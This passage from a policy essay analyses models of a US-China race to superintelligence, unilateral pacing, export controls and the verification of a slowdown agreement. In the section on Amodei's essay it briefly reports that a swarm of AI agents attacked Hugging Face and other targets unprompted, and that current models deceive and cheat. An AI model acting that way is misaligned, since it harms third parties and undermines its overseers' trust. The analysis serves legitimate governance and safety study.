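Suppose that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is at their moderate level of 0.2. Under their formulas, racing is best for two equal countries whatever the rival does if C is below about 0.76, and pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above about 2.16. Between these values they are in the Trust world. Now suppose one country has enough of a lead to win 73 per cent of the time if both behave alike. Both race if C is below about 0.70, only the laggard races if C is between about 0.70 and 1.57, and both pause if C is higher.

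A lead makes the leader more willing to be careful, which supports Aschenbrenner's case for a "healthy lead". But a lead also gives the laggard a reason to refuse a pause in some cases where equal countries could have agreed to one.

Greater certainty about how to build superintelligence makes restraint much harder, because a country that races can be more confident of winning. If uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the point at which equal countries pause regardless rises from 2.16 to about 8.9. A smaller prize makes restraint easier, because there is less to gain from racing.

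Roussel and colleagues describe the "pause" in their model as a temporary halt, but a country that pauses can still win. At parity and moderate uncertainty, it beats a racing rival about 32 per cent of the time. The pause is closer to slowing down than to stopping completely. A leader that stopped completely would eventually lose its lead, sooner if the follower could catch up quickly. The model leader's willingness to pause against a racer is therefore weak evidence that unilateral restraint would be wise.

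The 15 per cent figure also deserves caution. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of what AI researchers expect from advanced AI, which do not separate the danger caused by racing from the danger that would remain if a country took its time. If careful development still carried a 10 per cent risk, racing would add only 5 percentage points and would be more tempting.

### Racing, pacing and the speed of safety research

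*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Economists call the rate of such a risk the hazard.

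A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The result depends on where the hazard falls:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have nothing to agree on.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Strictly between the two, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
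- Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains stable and racing does not. A firm can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival is racing.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger and makes firms more willing to keep to a safe pace. A government that wanted restraint could fund this research without its rival's agreement.

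In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leading firm slows to a safe pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That small difference is enough to make a self-interested firm race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

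Two features of the pacing strategy would be hard for US policymakers to accept. The lagging firm does not slow down until it has caught up, so the leader has to give up its lead. And if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. On this account, the best time to begin pacing is before the gap between capability and safety becomes large.

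Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, though they suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In a disaster, these firms lose only their future profits. A government would presumably also care about its citizens' lives, which should make it more willing to pace. Governments may also care more than firms about their relative position. If a rival's progress hurts a country almost as much as its own progress helps, β is close to α and the lower cutoff is close to zero. The countries would then gain almost nothing by racing together, and pacing could be stable even at a low hazard. But the upper cutoff would not move, so each country would still race if it expected the other to.

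### What the models cannot settle

None of these models supplies a value for C, which compares two things that nobody has experienced. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win 100, then in the worked example racing is best whatever the rival does when losing to China is worth less than 70, and pausing is best whatever the rival does when losing is worth more than about 79. Two people who agree completely about the technical risks could still disagree about this value. One who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent totalitarian rule might say 30, and should race, while one who expects the United States to lose markets and influence but remain free and safe might say 90, and should pause.

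Leaders also act on the risk of catastrophe they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the government institutes that followed it. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Most of their evidence predates the second Trump administration, and a president who calls the alarm "a hoax" is in effect treating the danger as close to zero. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, and that President Xi has mentioned the loss of control in a speech. It is hard to tell from a speech how much risk he would accept to win.

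A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. One commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence built soon might give an ageing decision-maker a vastly longer life. Such a person could rationally accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

Two leaders who fear catastrophe may still race if neither knows what the other believes. Suppose Washington puts C at 3 but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing puts it at 1. If Beijing does put it at 1, it will race whatever happens, so Washington sees at most a 40 per cent chance that China will pause. Washington needs a 43 per cent chance to justify pausing itself, so it races. But Beijing may also put C at 3 and race because it has the same doubts about Washington. Each would then take the other's racing as proof that its doubts were justified. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments would need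 both a shared understanding of the risks and a way to check each other's conduct, which is harder if either can hide its progress or if inspections expose its secrets.

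## What happens if the United States slows down alone

Advocates of racing often treat an American slowdown as handing China the lead. How soon that would happen depends on the catch-up time, the months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. This can be longer than the lead. A Chinese developer six months behind can learn from what American companies have published, released or failed to protect, but once it has used that up, it has to discover the next step itself.

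### How fast a follower closes the gap

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled this process. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

- F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. Zero stands for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
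- a is the starting speed of the follower's own research.
- e^(γt) is the growth of the follower's research capacity as it adds compute. In Gan's example, capacity doubles every year.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the boost that better AI gives to research, which reaches tenfold at a capability of 1.
- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

The follower's progress is the sum of its own research and what it picks up from the leader. What it picks up shrinks as the gap narrows and disappears when the two are level.

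In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows why catching up takes longer than six months. The gap starts at 100 points. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the whole gap in six months. But after six months 31 points remain and the follower is gaining only 7.5 points a month, so it needs about another six months to draw level. In this version, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the monthly rate of diffusion and u is the ratio of the follower's gains from diffusion to those from its own research when the leader stops.

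Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out what would make them consistent. In the full model, the follower must get about 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. The model therefore shows that the United States could stop for a year and stay ahead if China relied that heavily on American work, not that it could do so in fact.

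A follower with more compute would catch up sooner. If it had as much as the leader and copied nothing, it would need only 4.4 months to make up the same six-month lag, because it would have more compute than the leader had while making the same progress.

The 12-month catch-up time is probably too long, because the follower in Gan's main example does research as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one between the two countries, and about 3.5 to one between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's own research would run at between a third and a little over half of the American pace. Gan's intermediate cases then imply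 that China would catch up roughly six to nine months after the United States stopped alone.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. Suppose the leader in the simple example slows from 16.7 points a month to 10. The gap then shrinks from 100 points towards about 50 and levels off there, because the follower has less to copy as it catches up. After 30 months, the leader has made the progress that would have taken 18 months at full speed, which gives it an extra year for safety work, and it still has about half its lead.

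This bargain gets worse as the follower becomes more self-sufficient. If half of the follower's initial progress came from its own research, the gap would settle at about 20 points. In both cases the leader also has less time to react later. In the first case, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to about eight.

If the leader advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research, the follower overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first. In Gan's full model, the leader must spend at least about 0.86 per cent of its compute on improving capabilities to avoid this, compared with the 50 per cent it spends at full speed. The minimum is this low only because the follower is so weak. With Parrack's ratios, it would be about 6 per cent based on the two countries' compute, or 14 per cent based on their leading companies' compute.

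In Gan's model, some domestic rules raise the danger even though they make the leader's own development safer. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races. The first column of figures assumes that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other country's AI, and the second assumes that both programmes run to completion.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both programmes finish |
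|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

Without a follower, the risk ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models would cut it to 68 per cent. With a follower, both measures backfire because they slow the leader late in development, when AI is already very capable. The follower then catches up, and two dangerous programmes run at once.

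The high percentages follow from an assumption that full-speed development by one country carries a 75 per cent risk, so they are a poor guide to the real danger. Comparing the rows is more useful. A pause lowers the risk far more if the leader spends it on safety research, and a rule that looks good for one country can look bad for two. Comparing the columns shows that the leader's own restraint removes only a small part of the risk unless it can somehow stop the follower's AI from causing a catastrophe.

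### What Amodei would slow

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" before slowing down. Two years later Amodei argued that it was time to start using that lead to slow down.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failings directly. He argued that an extra "year or two" of such work could greatly reduce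 the risk.

He asked for pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping them. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and agree on common limits with other companies in democracies. Anthropic could give evaluators this access on its own, but common limits need government help, partly because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate in some ways.

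*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check that safeguards worked as described. The government could block a model's release or internal use if the danger to the public was unacceptable.

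The most novel proposal is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The waiting period resembles the rule about older models in Gan's table. Gan's result is a reason to watch what China does while American companies wait, though it does not show that a wait of two or three months would backfire.

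Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full stop: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely. The first reason counts against the United States stopping alone, but not against a halt that also bound China. His case against a joint halt therefore depends on AI's benefits and on his confidence that developers can make it safe in time.

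The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50. He revised this to 85 after the November essay, and he says the driver has to stop. The comparison assumes that developers would get no warning before the edge, but Amodei thinks today's models already reveal a good deal about where the edge is.

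### Whether the lead is long enough

The AI Futures Project replied to Amodei the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China was "nowhere near that long". He doubted that developers were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping the research. On this view, the United States cannot gain enough time by slowing down alone, even if it uses its entire lead.

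Lifland also estimated how long Amodei's rules would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it applied throughout. Its six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

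Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because a company that has to wait can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. But Amodei's waiting period would have to be several times more effective than estimated to yield the year or two he hopes for.

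A limit on compute could gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute for capabilities research, with auditors verifying how they use it. They roughly estimate that such a cap would gain a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable. On the less favourable of Parrack's ratios, a Chinese company would do as much research as its American counterpart if the cap were 14 per cent, so the United States could probably stay ahead under a 15 per cent cap, but only narrowly.

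The AI Futures Project had earlier considered several domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It suggested that companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. This division does fairly well in Gan's table. The paper also suggested a nine-month lag on the models used for AI research and a limit on monthly risk, but Gan's versions of those two rules do badly against a racing follower. However, Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would give Chinese companies worse models to distil and less to steal. In Gan's model, this effect lets a leader slow down without losing its whole lead.

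Under the AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and then negotiate, the United States would be holding back alone until the talks succeeded or failed. Lifland hopes that pausing would show China that the United States is serious, but the US position would weaken as the talks went on. In the simple version of Gan's model, six months of failed talks would leave the United States with 31 of its 100 points. It would then have to race from a much weaker position or slow China down by other means.

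Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks the American lead should be measured in compute rather than models. China could erase a few months' lead in models overnight by stealing one, but it cannot steal nine times its own compute. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, the United States could match a Chinese research effort of half a unit and have 8.5 units left to run AI in the economy and the armed forces. China would have half a unit left, a seventeenth as much. Slowing down would also give American companies time to protect their secrets.

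He adds that pacing may slow development less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier developer might have avoided some of those delays. This is plausible, but a company that believed this argument would slow down without a law requiring it to.

Parrack acknowledges weak points in the compute argument. Rival American companies share the nine units, while Beijing might pool its one unit in a single project. Export controls might also fail. More compute helps only while American models are good enough to compete. If a Chinese model could improve itself much faster than an American one, the American advantage in compute might not make up for the difference.

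*America First*, an article from the summer of 2026, asked whether the United States could control the pace of AI without anyone's cooperation. Its subtitle describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model. Judging by the evidence on catch-up times, the United States could control the pace alone for some months. It would probably have to slow China as well to get the year or two that Amodei wants, and it would need China's agreement to get the many years that Lifland wants.

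### What ordinary safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a claim that opponents of regulation often imply, that any safety rule would make the United States lose the race. He looked at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

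Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that do such tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a company would spend $25 million on the same work. Training a future frontier model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. An American advantage of ten to one in compute would then fall to about 9.8 to one.

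Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each equal multiple of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2 per cent increase in costs would shorten it by about three to six days. Even if he had underestimated the increase tenfold and it were 20 per cent, the lead would shorten by one to two months.

Some of these rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander also argues that a small accident could frighten governments into much heavier regulation, so an inexpensive rule that halved the chance of such an accident would probably be worth its cost. He is more worried about laws like Colorado's, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Such laws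 slow the adoption of AI, which is the area where China hopes to do best.

His estimate covers rules that cost money but not rules that cause delays, and Amodei's November proposals include both. Testing and audits would reduce American companies' lead only slightly. A waiting period or a power to block training could reduce it much more, because these measures are meant to cause delay.

### Slowing the rival

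Alexander's main complaint was that people who feared losing the race worried about safety rules and ignored chip exports. He cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which had projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed the chip sales then under discussion, about twice as much. By the same conversion as before, if the ratio fell from ten to two and stayed there, the American lead would shrink by 8 to 17 months.

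Estimates of the current US advantage depend on what analysts count. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That is only about three to one, though the gap in computing power is larger. CSIS also complains that nobody has defined success for export controls, so analysts praise them one month and dismiss them the next.

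If the United States slows down, it also needs controls on its rival. Anthropic hopes such controls will secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches the "year or two" that Amodei wants for safety work. Without that lead, the United States could not safely take that long. Anthropic also argues that a close race discourages caution on both sides, because companies rush out their products and governments hesitate to regulate them. But chip controls and curbs on distillation would also protect Anthropic's business from Chinese competitors.

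In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, roughly what chip controls might do, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion, through better security and curbs on distillation, raises it to 14.9. These gains are small because the measures begin when the leader stops. Starting them earlier could also widen the gap before the pause. Gan leaves out what the measures would cost and whether they would work.

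American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills before Congress that would tighten export controls: the MATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Amodei supports all of them except the Remote Access Security Act; *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions only the other three. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

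The Trump administration has also loosened chip export controls, announcing in December 2025 that it would license the sale of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said that the United States was handing away its advantage. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that if there is no clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may not work and would needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

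That defence is reasonable on its own, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for racing. If superintelligence is far off, the United States can sell chips, but it can also take its time over safety. If it is close, a lead of a few months matters a great deal, and selling advanced chips to China shortens that lead. An administration that refuses to slow down because China would catch up has little reason to sell it those chips.

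Some supporters of exports reply that American chips would keep China dependent and discourage it from making its own. Alexander thinks this is naive, since Beijing has long wanted to be self-sufficient and can buy foreign chips while it builds its own factories. The Chinese cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes on the value of American chips also dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to develop its own.

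A more serious worry is that controls will provoke China to invest far more in making chips, or even to attack before it falls permanently behind. A Chinese leader who shared the winner-takes-all view that Triolo described in The Cairo Review would see the controls as an attempt to make China lose. Alexander answers that it is inconsistent to want a small lead, so as not to frighten China, while opposing safety rules because they might shrink that lead. He is right, but his argument doesn't apply to people who support both safety rules and a modest lead.

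Anthropic's hope of negotiating from strength has the same problem, because a lead long enough to allow time for safety work is also long enough to alarm a rival. Chinese commentators already suspect that the proposed slowdown is a form of containment. To persuade them otherwise, the United States would have to let China see that American companies had slowed down.

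## Whether an agreement to slow down could be checked and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other had done so. Opponents of an agreement doubt that either government could get enough evidence, soon enough, to rely on the other. They have several good reasons, only some of which depend on distrust of China.

### Why an agreement might protect nobody

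Research on AI software is easy to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. AI systems may also come to do most of this research, and a copy of a model is easier to hide than a team of scientists.

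Firms can also hide progress by not releasing their AI systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown was harder to sustain when firms could conceal progress until deployment, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival could respond.

Large numbers of chips are easier to find than software, but developers need fewer of them every year to train a model of a given ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites research showing that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, on that trend it would need about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and 15 in eight. One discovery can also bring years of savings at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

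Governments may find inspections unacceptable. In a 2020 article that Gan summarises, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who sees enough of a data centre to rule out secret training might also learn how its owner trains models, how guards protect the site and where a missile would do most damage. Limiting the inspector's access to protect this information would make secret training harder to rule out.

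Finally, punishment may come too late. Scher and colleagues, who want a pause, concede that if it leaves the chips in place, a country that walks out can start training almost immediately. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, they estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they think this would sacrifice too much. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either government a reason to keep its promises as technology, leaders and relative power change.

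### Counting chips

Defenders of verification start with AI chips because only a few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

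Existing chips are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million with no known owner.

Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute, so a Chinese declaration that listed only legally acquired chips could omit a large share of that compute.

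Inspectors could begin counting declared chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Chips that report their own location would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues say the technology is at an early stage and an owner could decline to update a chip's software.

### Checking what the chips are doing

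An agreement would probably let data centres keep serving customers but forbid them to train better models, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart without reading everything the centres process.

One approach is to limit the data traffic between machines. Chips that train a model together exchange updates far larger than a chatbot's answers. Suppose a model has a trillion internal values, each taking up one byte, and inspectors limit each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second. Sending one complete update would then take about 28 hours. Developers know ways to train with fewer or smaller updates, so the limit would slow training without ruling it out.

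Inspectors could also record samples of the work and run them again. If they repeat one computation in every thousand, chosen at random, someone who runs 5,000 forbidden ones has less than a 1 per cent chance of going undetected. But inspectors may need the company's code and its customers' data to repeat the work, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem. Cameras, power sensors and security features on the chips would provide further checks. If doubts remained, inspectors could switch the chips off.

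Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures together would be technically enough for known sites, mainly because switching them off always works. They don't cover legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Much of the equipment needed to check an agreement does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing purpose-built devices. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But nobody has yet shown that the devices would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

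A company could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector could rerun the steps between two copies to check whether the company had described the run truthfully. This would not detect a run the company never declared, so Scher also suggests testing models for unexplained gains in ability, which might reveal secret research once someone used its results.

A United Nations advisory paper (2025) lists several things inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much compute goes to training, where training data comes from and whether developers comply with safety evaluations.

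### Finding hidden sites

None of this works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Satellites can look for one without the host country's permission, and the best clue is usually the cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
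| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the study did not test the search on sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a country could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

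Electricity records offer a partial check, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so steady demand alone doesn't identify a data centre. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, and a cheating government could tell them not to, or build its own power supply.

### Watching the people

A secret project needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier research, few enough for investigators to interview many of them.

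Scher bases his proposal for rewarding informants on an American programme against financial fraud, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agreement could place similar auditors inside AI companies.

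Intelligence agencies could start looking for secret projects today, but nobody has set up an international reward and asylum scheme for AI researchers. Small projects would be the hardest to catch because they have few employees, and automated research could reduce the number further. Scher's best reply is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who want to advance the frontier must eventually test their ideas on more chips, which gives inspectors a better chance of finding them.

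Combining several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites, power records and informants each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a site within a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78 per cent. But all three are less likely to expose smaller sites.

### Two complete proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

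1. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that.
2. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
3. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.
4. Governments would ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify.
5. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then more forceful efforts to disrupt their projects.

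The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limits on training. If an H100 does 500 trillion useful operations a second, a rough but reasonable figure, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. The research ban, which is meant to stop better algorithms from making small clusters dangerous, is the most intrusive part and the hardest to check.

The treaty's drafters accept that it would require the United States to give up its lead, might expose sensitive information and currently has no political support. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

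The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The organisation describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

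In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes its main steps. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist. He also rejects the claim that the arrangement would be "trustless", because each government would still have to trust the declarations, monitoring devices and inspectors.

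Plan A avoids part of the secrecy problem by making many of the secrets public, so inspectors couldn't steal them. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* explains that frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. However, American companies would lose part of their advantage, and a hidden project could use the published methods.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The 98.5 per cent figure is more optimistic than the public evidence supports. If 1 million of today's 20.2 million chips have no known owner, about 5 per cent are unaccounted for.

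The two plans also treat hidden chips differently. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's argument that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. Scher and colleagues think the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, whatever their share of the total. Each view suits its own plan, because a small secret project falls further behind while the monitored projects advance but gains on them once they have stopped.

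Plan A would eventually enforce the agreement by equipping chips with software that lets either country halt them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also discusses "mutually assured compute destruction", which is related to the sabotage threats that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

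Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much simpler agreement, in which the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites can see sites that large, so the limit would be easy to check. It would not restrict the use of existing chips or improvements in algorithms.

Some of the technical work could begin before any negotiation. Fudenberg and Koh report that in 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI. Funding these tools would not commit the United States to any agreement, and without them its negotiators would have little to offer.

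### How long an agreement could hold

Gan's model of an agreement shows why verification might work at first and fail later. Two countries pause, and each decides whether to secretly break the agreement. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and its rival never responds, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival breaks it.

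A country that is caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival resumes the race. If the chance of being caught is 32 per cent, breaking out is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. If the chance is any higher, breaking out is worth less than complying.

Neither side will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so an agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than that.

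Deterring cheating becomes more expensive during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. A project that starts cheating in the second year would make the same progress faster than one that started on the first day because it would have more chips. In Gan's example, China's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. This leaves inspectors less time to detect cheating, so both countries have to pay for more inspections. After month 18.9 in the example, the inspections would cost more than cooperation is worth.

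| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
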